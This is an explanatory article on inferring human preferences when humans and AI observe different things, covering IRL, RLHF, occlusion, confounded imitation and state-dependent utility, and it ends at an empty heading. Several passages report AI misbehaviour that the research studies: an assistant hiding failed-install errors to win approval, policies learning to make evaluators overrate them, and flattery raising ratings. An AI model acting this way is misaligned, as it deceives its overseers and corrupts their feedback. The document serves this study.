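# Inferring human preferences when the human and the AI see different things

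## How preferences are inferred, and who fails to see what

In reward learning, a machine learning system infers what people want from their behaviour or feedback. The field exists because goals are hard to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A programmer can write a formula over the robot's sensor readings that roughly captures the task, but the robot may then score well on the formula while doing something nobody wanted. Learning the goal from people avoids the formula but requires an assumption about how people's behaviour relates to what they want. Researchers usually assume that the person and the machine see the same things. When they don't, the machine can mistake a person's knowledge or mistakes for their preferences.

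### States, rewards and returns

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that improve by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces it with a thermostat. At each step the world is in some state, here the temperature of the room. The agent takes an action (turning the heater on or off), and the next state depends partly on that action and partly on physics the agent does not control. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation, such as "heater on below 70°F, otherwise off."

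A reward is a number attached to a single state or step. In Lambert's thermostat example, the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. A trajectory is one complete course of events, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it. If the room passes through 65, 67, 69 and 71 degrees, the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1, for a return of 2. Many formulations multiply later rewards by a discount factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, the same trajectory has a return of 0.81 + 0.73, or about 1.54. The best policy has the highest expected return, averaged over any randomness in the environment.

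A designer supplies the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, but in reward learning the machine has to learn the reward, which represents how much a person values a state or step. For a chatbot, Lambert treats the user's prompt as the state and the whole reply as one action, so a trajectory is a single exchange. An AI agent that runs commands and browses the web for an hour produces a much longer trajectory, and the person who asked for the work may read only the last message.

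### Watching people and asking them

The older of the two common methods is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. For example, an IRL system might observe someone working a heater by hand and search for a reward function that would make those actions sensible. To do this, it needs an account of how a person with a given reward function would act, which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls a behavioural model. The simplest behavioural model assumes the person acts optimally, while others allow for mistakes.

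Skalse and Abate describe two difficulties that no amount of data can remove. The first is ambiguity. Somebody who keeps a room at 70°F may care about their own comfort or about a houseplant, and would use the heater the same way in either case. Ambiguity can also be purely mathematical. Suppose the reward function adds a bonus for entering a certain state and subtracts the same bonus, adjusted for discounting, for leaving it. The bonus changes no decisions, so no record of decisions can reveal it. The second difficulty is that the behavioural model will be wrong. A complete account of how human preferences produce human behaviour would, as Skalse and Abate put it, settle many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. IRL systems use a much cruder model, which usually assumes that the person sees the true state.

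Demonstration also has a more practical limit, because people can recognise some behaviour that they cannot demonstrate. For example, anyone can tell which of two attempts by a simulated robot looks more like a backflip, even though nobody could move its many joints to show it how to do one. Christiano and colleagues built a system that showed hired contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. The system fitted a neural network, called the reward model, to their answers and trained the robot to score well on that model while contractors continued to compare new clips. A contractor typically took three to five seconds to answer a question. The feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's experience, and about an hour of feedback was enough for the robot to learn the backflip.

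Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to people's comparisons of AI behaviour, then trains the AI to score well on it. The evaluator is the person whose feedback trains the AI. RLHF was later applied to language models. Lambert's recipe for them starts with a model that can already follow instructions, fits a reward model to human preferences between its replies, and then optimises the language model against the reward model. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a chatbot, alongside methods such as reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

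*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats demonstrations in IRL and comparisons in RLHF as the same kind of evidence, a choice from a set of options. An evaluator who compares two clips chooses from a known set of two. A person who demonstrates a task implicitly chooses from every trajectory they could have produced. The demonstration carries more information because it was chosen over more alternatives. It is also riskier to interpret, because the algorithm has to assume what the alternatives were, and a wrong assumption distorts the reward it infers. The assumption can be wrong, for example, because it includes an option the person never noticed.

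### What a comparison reveals to a machine when the evaluator sees everything

People do not always pick the better option, so the behavioural model has to allow for error. The standard choice in this literature is Boltzmann rationality: a person chooses better options more often, with odds that grow exponentially with the difference in value. Write G(A) and G(B) for the returns of two trajectories. The probability that the evaluator prefers A is then

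P(A over B) = exp(β·G(A)) / (exp(β·G(A)) + exp(β·G(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(G(A) − G(B)))).

The number β measures how reliably the evaluator chooses the higher-value option. At β = 0 the evaluator is equally likely to choose either option, and when β is large they almost always choose the better one.

If two trajectories have returns of 3 and 1, the difference is 2. With β = 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), so the evaluator picks the better trajectory about 88% of the time. A less reliable evaluator with β = 0.5 picks it about 73% of the time. Only the difference matters, so returns of 103 and 101 also give 88% when β = 1. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' Elo scores predicts how often one beats the other.

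A single answer shifts the odds. Suppose the machine assigns equal probability to A being better by 2 and to B being better by 2. If the evaluator picks A, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to 88%, and a second, independent pick of A raises it to 98%.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that unlimited comparisons from an evaluator who sees everything determine the return function up to an added constant. With enough repetitions, the machine learns each choice probability exactly and can invert the formula, dividing the natural logarithm of the odds by β to get the difference in returns. Suppose β = 1 and the evaluator prefers A to B 88% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. The odds of choosing A over B are about 7.4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 7.4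 is about 2, so A is worth 2 more than B. The same calculation makes B worth 1 more than C. The returns could then be 3, 1 and 0, or 103, 101 and 100.

The leftover constant doesn't affect which policy is best, because it shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount. The reward of each step may remain uncertain, since different step-by-step rewards can add up to the same returns, but in a fixed environment this doesn't change what the AI should do. In this sense the return function is identifiable, because unlimited data would determine everything about it that affects which policy the AI should choose.

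The result depends heavily on the exact form of the evaluator's errors, as Skalse and colleagues stress. An AI would learn less from an evaluator who never erred. If three trajectories were worth 0, 1 and 10, and another three were worth 0, 9 and 10, such an evaluator would rank both sets the same way. But an AI choosing between the middle trajectory for certain and a coin flip between the best and the worst should take the coin flip in the first case and the middle trajectory in the second. The AI can learn how far apart the values are from the evaluator's errors, because people confuse close options more often than distant ones. Real errors do not fit the formula exactly. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a contractor answered at random, since human raters still make some mistakes however large the difference.

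So the theorem describes a best case, which makes it a useful benchmark. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) keeps the Boltzmann form and the unlimited data and changes only what the evaluator can see. The guarantee can then fail because of that change, not because the data is noisy or limited.

### Three ways to see different things

An observation is what a person or machine receives from the world at one step. It may be the full state, part of it, or a noisy reading of it. Under partial observability, a person or machine must judge or act on observations that leave out some of the state.

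A belief is the set of probabilities somebody assigns to what they cannot see. Observations inform beliefs but do not fully determine them. Two neighbours looking at the same dark house may have different beliefs about whether anyone is home if only one of them watched the owners drive off an hour ago. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study the machine's beliefs, which are computed with Bayes' rule from the whole history of observations and actions. Human beliefs need not obey Bayes' rule, and they can be wrong. In the model of Lang and colleagues, the evaluator may hold any probabilities that add up to one.

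Private information is what one party has observed and the other has not. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) define an AI as having no private information if the human's observations determine everything the AI observed. Both sides can have private information at once.

It matters a good deal whether the human or the AI fails to see something, and what they miss. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) lists separately what a human demonstrator may miss and what a learning robot may miss, including each other's observations. Three gaps matter most for inferring preferences.

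**The AI misses some of what the human does.** A kitchen robot sees a cook walk into the pantry and come out with flour, but doesn't see which jars the cook passed over. The robot is missing data, so better cameras would help. Even without them, if its model of the cook's behaviour is sound, it can weigh the things the cook might have done out of sight by their probability. More of the same data helps only up to a point, because the robot's model of what it can't see may be wrong. Zolnouri and Cayci prove an error bound for a related case, in which the machine has only noisy observations of the states that people's preferences concern. One part of the error shrinks as people supply more comparisons, but another part comes from the machine's imperfect model of the hidden states and remains however many comparisons people supply.

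**The AI does not know what the human saw or believed.** Suppose a man walks across town to a café that closed an hour ago. He may have wanted the walk, or he may have thought the café was open. Even a perfect recording of his route would not show which, because his behaviour depends on both his values and his beliefs, and the AI observes only the behaviour. Osa and colleagues describe a similar case in which a person steps around an obstacle that a robot cannot detect, and the robot learns to make the same detour where there is no obstacle. The analysis has to ask whether any amount of behaviour could separate beliefs from values, and what extra assumptions would make that possible.

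**The human misses some of what the AI saw or did.** Lang and colleagues use the example of an assistant that tries to install software, fails, and hides the error messages. The user sees a clean screen and approves. The feedback reflects what Lang and colleagues call the observation return, which is the return the evaluator expects given what they saw and what they believe about the rest. Training makes this case different from the cook's pantry and the closed café, where a mistaken inference doesn't change the behaviour used as evidence. During training, the AI's policy changes in response to the evaluator's mistakes, and a policy scores better if it happens to make the evaluator overrate it. The analysis therefore has to cover the behaviour that the feedback rewards as well as the reward function that the AI infers.

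These cases overlap somewhat. A robot that cannot see an obstacle is missing a fact about the world, and therefore also a fact about what the person was responding to. The remedies still differ, because a sensor that detects real obstacles would not help the robot understand a person who walked around an obstacle that was never there.

### When human and AI act together

In the methods described so far, one side acts while the other watches or judges. In an assistance game, both act in the same world. Human and AI share one reward function, but only the human knows it, so the AI has to learn it while helping. Emmons and colleagues trace the idea to earlier work on assistants with hidden goals and to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which recast IRL as a two-player game. This lets the human act in order to be understood. Osa and colleagues report from that work that the human may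 accept a lower reward for a while if doing so gives the robot more information about the goal. Such teaching appears without being programmed in because it is part of the best joint strategy. RLHF is a narrow special case of an assistance game in which the human can only state preferences. Past analyses of assistance games assumed that both players see the full state of the world. Emmons and colleagues drop that assumption in the partially observable assistance game, or POAG, where either player may know something about the world that the other does not, and either can act in ways that change what the other sees.

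## When the AI misses what the human did or saw

*A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (Bogert and Doshi, 2021) is motivated by a robot that learns to sort onions by watching a person at a conveyor belt. The robot sometimes loses sight of the person, usually because a colleague has walked in front of the camera. Researchers call this occlusion. The robot can detect which frames are missing, so it could skip them and learn from the rest, but this can bias the reward it infers.

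### Filling in the hidden steps

Many IRL methods treat the reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as "put a blemished onion in the bin" or "put a good onion back on the belt." The algorithm counts how often each feature occurs in an average demonstration, then searches for weights that would produce behaviour with the same averages. Suppose colleagues tend to block the camera just as the worker turns to the bin. Dropping those frames removes many binned onions from the count but few returned ones, so the algorithm underestimates how much the worker cares about binning bad onions. More recordings from the same angle would not correct the error.

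*A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2018) describes two ways to handle steps the camera misses. The older method counts features only in places the camera can see, both for the worker and for the policies the algorithm tries out. This makes the comparison fair but ignores whatever the hidden steps could have revealed. The newer method, expectation-maximisation (EM), fills each gap with a weighted mixture of everything that could have happened in it. The algorithm starts with a guess at the reward weights, which implies a policy. In the E-step, it weights each possible completion of a gap by its probability, given the visible steps and the current policy, and computes the feature averages over that mixture. In the M-step, it refits the reward weights to those averages. The new reward weights imply a new policy, which changes the probabilities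 of the completions, so the algorithm repeats both steps until the reward weights settle.

For example, the camera might record the worker inspecting a blemished onion, miss one frame, and then record the worker reaching for the next onion with an empty hand. Under the current policy, the worker bins the onion with probability 0.6, returns it to the belt with probability 0.2, and keeps holding it with probability 0.2. The empty hand rules out the last option. The other two probabilities add up to 0.8, so the E-step adds 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 to the count for binning and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 to the count for returning.

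The method's main weakness is that its weights come from the policy it is trying to learn. If the first guess is poor, EM fills the gaps with behaviour that supports that guess, and can settle on a wrong answer that no small change would improve. The usual precaution is to run it from several random starting points and keep the solution with the highest entropy, which assumes the least beyond what is needed to fit the data.

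### Noisy sensing

Often the AI has a reading for every step, but the readings are unreliable. Shahryari and Doshi (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, had a robot hide from a patrolling robot and learn its route mostly from sound. Loudness falls with the square of distance, so one reading suggests how far away the patroller is, and a change in loudness suggests whether it is approaching. A simple method picks the most likely position and action at each moment separately, so it can infer that the patroller jumped from one end of a corridor to the other between two readings. Shahryari and Doshi instead ran EM over whole trajectories, weighting each by how well it fitted both the sounds and the patroller's possible movements. In physical trials, the hiding robot had 30 minutes to learn the route and reach its goal unseen. It succeeded in 7 of 10 runs with EM,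 4 of 10 with the simple method and 1 of 10 when it set off at a random time. Ten runs per method is a small sample, though EM also did better in simulations.

Some readings don't come from the demonstrator. Bogert and Doshi assign each reading a probability that it came from the demonstrator rather than from another person or object in view. In a simulated grid world with reasonably good source labels, their method did nearly as well as one that had the true trajectories, even with 13 sources of stray readings. When the algorithm attributed every reading to the demonstrator, its error rose rapidly as sources were added. Their model can also learn to use indirect evidence, such as the reflection of a hidden onion in a chrome robot arm.

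Sengadu Suresh and Doshi (2021), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, handle gaps and noise together without EM's alternating steps. For a candidate reward R, they add up the probability of the visible data Y over every way Z of completing the hidden part:

P(Y | R) = Σ P(Y, Z | R), summed over all Z.

The method, marginal maximum a posteriori (marginal-MAP) estimation, combines this with a prior over rewards and searches directly for the most probable reward. The test used 12 recordings of a person sorting onions, with about four hidden states in each and an estimated 30% error rate in what the camera system reported. A robot arm then sorted 50 fake onions using the learned policy. Of the onions it put in the bin, 92% were blemished, compared with 61.5% for a version of expectation-maximization (EM) extended to handle noise. It caught 77% of the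 blemished onions, compared with 64% for EM, and marginal-MAP learned more than ten times faster than EM.

These methods still need a good deal of prior knowledge. The learner must know how the world responds to actions, and in Sengadu Suresh and Doshi's version it must also know the camera's error rates. They state that their expert sees the true state perfectly, which is plausible for a worker holding an onion. Their method therefore handles cases where the learner misses what the worker did, but not cases where the worker acted for a reason only the worker could see.

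### The coffee tin

Suppose 60% of people prefer coffee to tea, and the coffee tin has a 40% chance of being empty, regardless of a person's taste. Everyone takes their favourite drink if it is available. A woman looks in the tin and makes tea. The AI sees her make it but has not looked in the tin.

If the AI assumes a full tin, it concludes that she certainly prefers tea, because a coffee lover would have made coffee. But there are two ways to end up with tea. She may be a tea lover, with probability 0.4, or a coffee lover who found the tin empty, with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The correct figure is

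P(prefers tea | makes tea) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.24) = 0.4 / 0.64 = 62.5%.

Her choice still raises the probability from 40%, but it is much weaker evidence than it looked. The AI has never opened the tin, so the strength of the evidence depends on how often the AI thinks the tin is empty. If it thought the tin was empty only 10% of the time, the same cup of tea would raise the probability to 87%.

More observations help only if the hidden fact varies. If the tin is empty or full independently each morning, a second cup of tea raises the probability that the woman prefers tea to 81%. If the same tin stands empty all week, a coffee lover would make tea every day, so the probability is still 62.5% after the fifth cup. The calculation also assumes that the woman is right about the tin, since a coffee lover who wrongly thought it was empty would make tea too.

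### Copying someone who sees more

An AI might try to avoid the problem through imitation learning, which means copying people without asking what they want. The coffee tin has a close counterpart there, a hidden factor that influences both an action and its outcome, which statisticians call an unobserved confounder. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of drone footage of a highway. The drone records the positions and speeds of the cars but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver behind can see and responds to.

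In the paper's small model, every variable is 0 or 1. The correct action depends on the traffic and the tail light of the car ahead, and a driver who sees both earns a reward of 1 every time. The drone footage doesn't show the tail light, which is lit half the time whatever the traffic, so the driver seems to choose at random. Even with unlimited footage, an imitator that brakes exactly as often as the driver would match the light only by chance and earn 0.5 on average. Inferring the driver's preferences from the same footage would also go wrong, because a driver who reacts precisely to the light looks like one who doesn't care whether they brake.

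A machine that can't see a car's indicator light can also get cause and effect wrong. *Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift* (Etesami and Geiger, 2020) gives an example in which a slower car signals, the driver behind brakes, and the slower car pulls out. In data without the indicator light, the slower car pulls out only when the driver behind brakes. A machine could conclude that accelerating makes the slower car stay in its lane, then accelerate and cause a crash.

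Imitation still earns the expert's reward when the imitator sees everything the expert used to decide, and no other hidden factor links the expert's action to the rest of the system. Zhang and colleagues also give a condition for cases where the two see different things. Given only a diagram of what causes what, imitation is guaranteed to work if and only if there is some set of variables visible to the imitator that, once held fixed, leaves the action connected to the reward only through the action's own effects. For example, if the tail light influenced the driver but made no difference to the reward, copying the driver's response to the traffic would be good enough.

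An imitator can do worse when it uses more of the variables it sees. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the imitator could also see a car in the left lane braking. That braking depended on the tail light and on the weather, and the weather also affected the reward. Among moments when the left-lane car brakes equally hard, the light and the weather are correlated, because each helps to explain the braking. The driver responds to the light, so the driver's action is also correlated with the weather, and an imitator that sees neither the light nor the weather cannot reproduce that correlation. On a measure of how far an imitator's rewards were from the expert's, where 0 is a perfect match, the imitator that ignored the left-lane car scored 0.0018 and the one that used it scored 0.2937.

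When the diagram alone doesn't guarantee that the imitator can match the expert's reward, the numbers in the data sometimes show that it can. If the action affects the reward only through some recorded variable, the imitator may be able to choose a policy that gives this variable the same distribution as it had under the expert. That policy matches the expert's reward, even though the imitator never observes the reward.

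Etesami and Geiger take another route, which requires knowing how the sensors err. Suppose the light is on half the time, the driver brakes exactly when it is on, and a sensor reports the light correctly 90% of the time. The driver then brakes while the sensor reads "on" in 45% of all moments and while it reads "off" in 5%. Write x for the share of moments when the light is on and the driver brakes, and y for the share when it is off and the driver brakes. The data give two equations:

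0.9x + 0.1y = 0.45 and 0.1x + 0.9y = 0.05.

The only solution is x = 0.5 and y = 0, which is the driver's true policy. This method works when the matrix of sensor error rates is invertible. Without a sensor for the light, the only constraint is x + y = 0.5, which also fits a driver who ignores the light and brakes at random, so the method returns a set of candidate policies. Even the exact policy is useful only to an imitator that can see the light while driving.

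Later papers extend these results. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives a criterion for several actions in a row. Its example is a driver who responds to a horn that a silent video does not record. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) separates what only the expert sees from noise that neither the expert nor the imitator sees, and uses earlier parts of each trajectory to correct for the noise. Its algorithm outperformed earlier causal methods on simulated control tasks.

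### Moods and mixed groups of raters

The hidden factor can also be inside the person. Someone reading a chatbot's reply may be amused by the first paragraph and annoyed by the third, and their rating depends on both. Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, model this with an internal state that the AI never observes. This internal state changes during the interaction, and the person's satisfaction at each step depends on it, the visible state and the AI's action.

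Kausik and colleagues prove that the AI doesn't need to identify the mood. It can average over the moods that the visible history makes likely, and the expected reward of any policy based on that history stays exactly the same. But the reward then depends on the whole history, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with length. The researchers use a combination lock to show how feedback helps. A lock with six digits and ten options for each has a million combinations, but someone who hears a click whenever the digits so far are correct needs at most 60 tries. Feedback during an interaction can likewise greatly reduce the number of tries needed to learn, provided the algorithm uses the way the internal state builds up instead of treating every history as a separate case. One drawback is that the model counts the person's satisfaction as the reward, whatever caused it, so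 an AI that flatters a reader into a good mood does better by the model's standard.

When many people supply the feedback, the AI usually doesn't know who gave which answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the reward model's input, including differences between raters and facts that the rater sees but the AI does not. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of them come from high-income families and would rather read about things other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but hurts poorer students a lot.

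Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option beats the alternatives. This can differ sharply from ranking by average value. Suppose 80% of users value essay tips at 1 and grant information at 0, while 20% value grant information at 10 and essay tips at 0. Grant information is worth 2 on average and essay tips 0.8. But if all users pick the option they value more, essay tips win 80% of comparisons and the reward model ranks them first. Fitting a model to numerical ratings by least squares would recover the averages, if people could give such ratings accurately.

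An empty coffee tin causes the same kind of error when an AI learns from a group. 60% of people prefer coffee, but over many mornings 64% make tea because the tin is sometimes empty. An AI that pools their choices without accounting for the empty tin would rank tea first and serve it even on days when the tin is full and most people would rather have coffee.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a range of possible values for each option instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that something relevant is missing, but doesn't identify it. They tried this on chatbot data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which. The method detected the conflict, and penalising replies with a wide range made the reward model much less likely to favour replies that complied with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to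 get around a chatbot's safety training. The method would help little with a tin that stayed empty throughout data collection, because everyone's answers would agree.

### How an error about the world becomes an error about the reward

In all these calculations the AI needs probabilities for what it cannot see, such as the 0.4 for the empty tin. It has to learn these probabilities and will get them somewhat wrong. Zolnouri and Cayci trace how such errors affect the inferred reward. Their AI has a learned model of how hidden states change and what observations they produce. At each step it predicts the next hidden state, then uses Bayes' rule to correct the prediction when a new observation arrives. A flawed model adds a new error at every step, and the correction can enlarge earlier errors.

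Whether the errors stay under control depends on how quickly the past stops mattering. Take any two hidden states and compare the distributions of what comes next after the same action. Their overlap is 1 if the current state makes no difference and 0 if the two states lead to entirely different places. Call the smallest such overlap κP, and let κΦ be the smallest overlap between the observations that two hidden states produce. Zolnouri and Cayci's mixing condition is

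α = (1 − κP)(4 − 3κΦ) < 1.

When it holds, the expected error in the machine's belief after t steps is at most the error added per step multiplied by (1 − α^t)/(1 − α). With κP = 0.8 and κΦ = 0.5, α is 0.5, so the expected error is never more than twice the error added per step, however long the trajectory is.

The condition is hard to satisfy, especially when the world changes slowly or the observations are informative. Informative observations make it harder because an AI with a wrong model can draw a strong wrong conclusion from a clear reading. To see the effect of slow change, suppose the coffee tin stays as it is from one day to the next with probability 0.9, whether full or empty. Then κP is only 0.2, and the condition holds only if κΦ is above about 0.92, so the AI's observations must reveal almost nothing about the tin. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that the condition can be too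 strict for nearly deterministic worlds. When it fails, their theorem gives no guarantee, although the AI's beliefs may still be accurate.

The belief error then causes an error in the learned reward, because the machine describes each trajectory by its expected features under its beliefs and so fits people's comparisons to slightly wrong descriptions of what they compared. The bound on the error in the reward weights has three parts. The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The model error comes from the mistaken beliefs. The third part comes from regularisation, a deliberate adjustment that keeps the estimate stable. With the amount of regularisation that Zolnouri and Cayci choose, the model and regularisation parts both scale with the square root of the belief error, ε. Once the number of comparisons is well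 beyond the order of 1/ε, these two parts dominate, and further comparisons improve the bound very little.

A better world model would improve the AI's inferences, and the AI can learn one from recordings of actions and observations that nobody has judged. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that a version of EM gets close to the true model if it starts close enough to that model. The bound is more useful for showing which errors remain than for predicting their size, because it multiplies both the sampling error and the model error by a constant that grows exponentially with the largest possible difference in return between two trajectories. For a difference of 10, the constant is about 22,000.

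The theorem also assumes that people's answers follow the Boltzmann formula, applied to the beliefs that a perfect reasoner with the true model would form from the machine's own observations. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a person who knows more than the machine because they have looked in the coffee tin, or a person who misremembers what was in it.

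## Why choices alone do not separate beliefs from values

Suppose two people decide each morning whether to carry an umbrella. The first thinks the chance of rain is 0.2 and would lose 10 units by getting wet. The second thinks the chance is 0.5 and would lose only 4. An umbrella saves the first person 0.2 × 10 = 2 units on average and the second 0.5 × 4 = 2, so each carries one whenever the nuisance of carrying it is less than 2. As long as their beliefs stay the same, an AI could watch them for years with perfect sensors and never see them make different choices.

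The difference matters once the AI knows more than they do. Suppose it has a forecast that puts the chance of rain at 0.9, and both people have heavy bags today, so the burden of carrying an umbrella is 5. The umbrella's expected benefit is 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the first person, so the AI should bring it, but only 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 for the second, so the AI should leave it at home. The AI cannot work out from the record of past mornings which of the two it is serving.

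### Why bets and new evidence don't settle it

Offering people bets doesn't necessarily reveal their beliefs, because what they will pay also depends on how much money is worth to them in each outcome. Suppose one person thinks the chance of rain is 20% and another thinks it is 50%. If a dollar is worth the same to them in any weather, the first would pay up to 20 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and the second would pay up to 50 cents. But suppose the second person spends their money on outings that rain would spoil, so a dollar is worth four times as much to them on a dry day. At 20 cents, the ticket gains them 80 cents if it rains and loses them 20 cents if it doesn't. They think the two outcomes equally likely, and the loss counts four times over, so it exactly offsets the gain. The most they would pay is therefore also 20 cents.

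Economists call this state-dependent utility: the value of an outcome depends on the state of the world in which it arrives. Write p(s) for the probability a person assigns to state s, and u(s, x) for the value to them of outcome x in that state. If option f leads to outcome f(s) in state s, its expected value is

Σ p(s) · u(s, f(s)), summed over all states s.

Any other probabilities q that give every state some chance fit the same choices if the values are rescaled to v(s, x) = (p(s)/q(s)) · u(s, x). In each state q·v equals p·u, so every option keeps the same expected value. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) uses this argument to show that choices can reveal which states a person treats as impossible, but nothing else about the probabilities. In the umbrella case, raising the chance of rain from 0.2 to 0.5 multiplies all values in the rain by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and all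 values on a dry day by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The loss from getting wet falls from 10 to 4, and a dry-day dollar becomes worth four rainy-day dollars.

Watching people react to new evidence can tell these two people apart, but only if carrying an umbrella is equally annoying in rain and on dry days. Suppose dark clouds are four times as likely before rain as before a dry day. By Bayes' rule, they raise the first person's probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.5 and the second's from 0.5 to 0.8. The umbrella is then worth 5 to the first and 3.2 to the second, so if carrying it is a burden of 4 to both, only the first will take it. But suppose the second person minds carrying it less in rain and more on dry days, by the same factors of 0.4 and 1.6. A burden that the first person counts as c then averages 0.8 × 0.4c + 0.2 × 1.6c = 0.64c for the second. The second person takes the umbrella when 3.2 exceeds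 0.64c, or when c is below 5, and so does the first. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, state that, in general, two people whose probabilities and values differ by such a rescaling still make the same choices after both update on the same event.

This result narrows the problem somewhat. If both people update by Bayes' rule, an AI that passes on its evidence and lets them choose doesn't need to know which person it is helping. An AI that substitutes its own probability for theirs does need to know, because the same evidence could not bring both people to 0.9. The first person would need evidence 36 times as likely before rain as before dry weather, and the second only 9 times as likely. Even with the rescaled nuisance, an AI working from 0.9 should bring the first person an umbrella at any cost below 9, but the second only at a cost below about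 6.9.

### The assumption behind unique probabilities

The standard theory of choice under uncertainty seems to contradict this, but it considers only utility functions that give an outcome the same value in every state. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if they had such a utility function and exactly one set of probabilities. Without the restriction on utility functions, the probabilities would not be unique.

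Two of the axioms, P3 and P4, seem to justify that restriction. P3 requires a person to rank outcomes the same way in every state. Karni and Schmeidler give the example of someone strolling in a park, who violates P3 by preferring to have an umbrella if it rains and not to have one if it is sunny. P4 requires that a person who prefers betting on one event over another does so whatever the size of the prize. Some kinds of state-dependent utility violate P4, so they can be detected from choices. In Karni and Schmeidler's life insurance example, a person's utility for money equals its amount in states where they are alive and the square root of its amount in states where they are dead. This person could bet on an event with probability 1/20 in which they are alive, or on one with probability 1/3 in which they are dead. With a prize of $100, the first bet is worth 5 and the second about 3.3.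 With a prize of $25, they are worth 1.25 and about 1.7, so the preference reverses.

Rescaling causes no such reversal. It leaves every choice unchanged, so it can't violate an axiom about choices. Savage's axioms therefore establish that a state-independent account of the person exists, but they give no reason to think it is the true one. As Baccelli puts it, the extra assumption is not behavioural. The economist Robert Aumann raised this difficulty in a letter to Savage, who conceded that "the problem is serious" but said he would live with it until something better came along.

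In *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2025) reworks the example from those letters. A man is paralysed by an illness from which he may recover, and his wife is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery. If a dollar is worth three times as much to her when her husband is well, her indifference implies that she thinks the chance is 75%. Both accounts predict which insurance she will buy, but they may differ on whether she will book a holiday for next summer. An AI needs to get that kind of prediction right to help her.

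Critics of Savage have proposed several kinds of additional evidence. The economist Jacques Drèze argued that an observer can identify someone's probabilities only where that person can influence what happens. If people's efforts change the probabilities, a single rescaling of their values has to offset several sets of probabilities at once, which is impossible when the sets vary enough. A survey by Drèze and Rustichini accepts that choices don't identify probabilities when people can't influence the outcome. Baccelli disputes that influence is necessary, because choices may also reveal the beliefs of some people who don't follow expected utility theory, such as those who judge each option by the least favourable of several probabilities. Baccelli's argument has to assume that the rescaling is the same for every option. It also doesn't help with the two umbrella carriers, who maximise expected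 value and can't change the weather.

Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, add preferences under a hypothetical set of probabilities. An observer could ask both umbrella carriers what they would do if the chance of rain were one half. The first would accept a carrying cost of up to 5 and the second up to 2, so the observer could tell them apart. The method depends on people's answers matching how they would really act. According to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), the result also depends on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical probabilities and may not be unique. The same paper elaborates a different set of axioms, first designed by Karni and Schmeidler, that guarantees uniqueness.

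Tsakas's own solution uses a second uncertain fact, which he calls a proxy. Suppose the paralysed man joins a drug trial and has a 50% chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she no longer cares which one he took, so bets about the drug can reveal her beliefs about it. She might think there is an 80% chance that he got the drug if he recovers, and a 40% chance if he doesn't. The two figures must average out to the known 50%, so if x is her probability of recovery,

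0.8x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.5, which gives x = 0.25.

She therefore gives a probability of 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 to his taking the placebo and recovering. Since the placebo itself has probability 0.5, she thinks he has a 10% chance of recovery without the drug, which is what she believed before anyone mentioned a trial. The calculation fails if she thinks the drug makes no difference, because the two conditional figures would then be equal. An observer can test for this, but has to assume that she has no other stake in the drug, that she accepts the 50% figure, and that she thinks the placebo does nothing.

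### When the person's reasoning is unknown too

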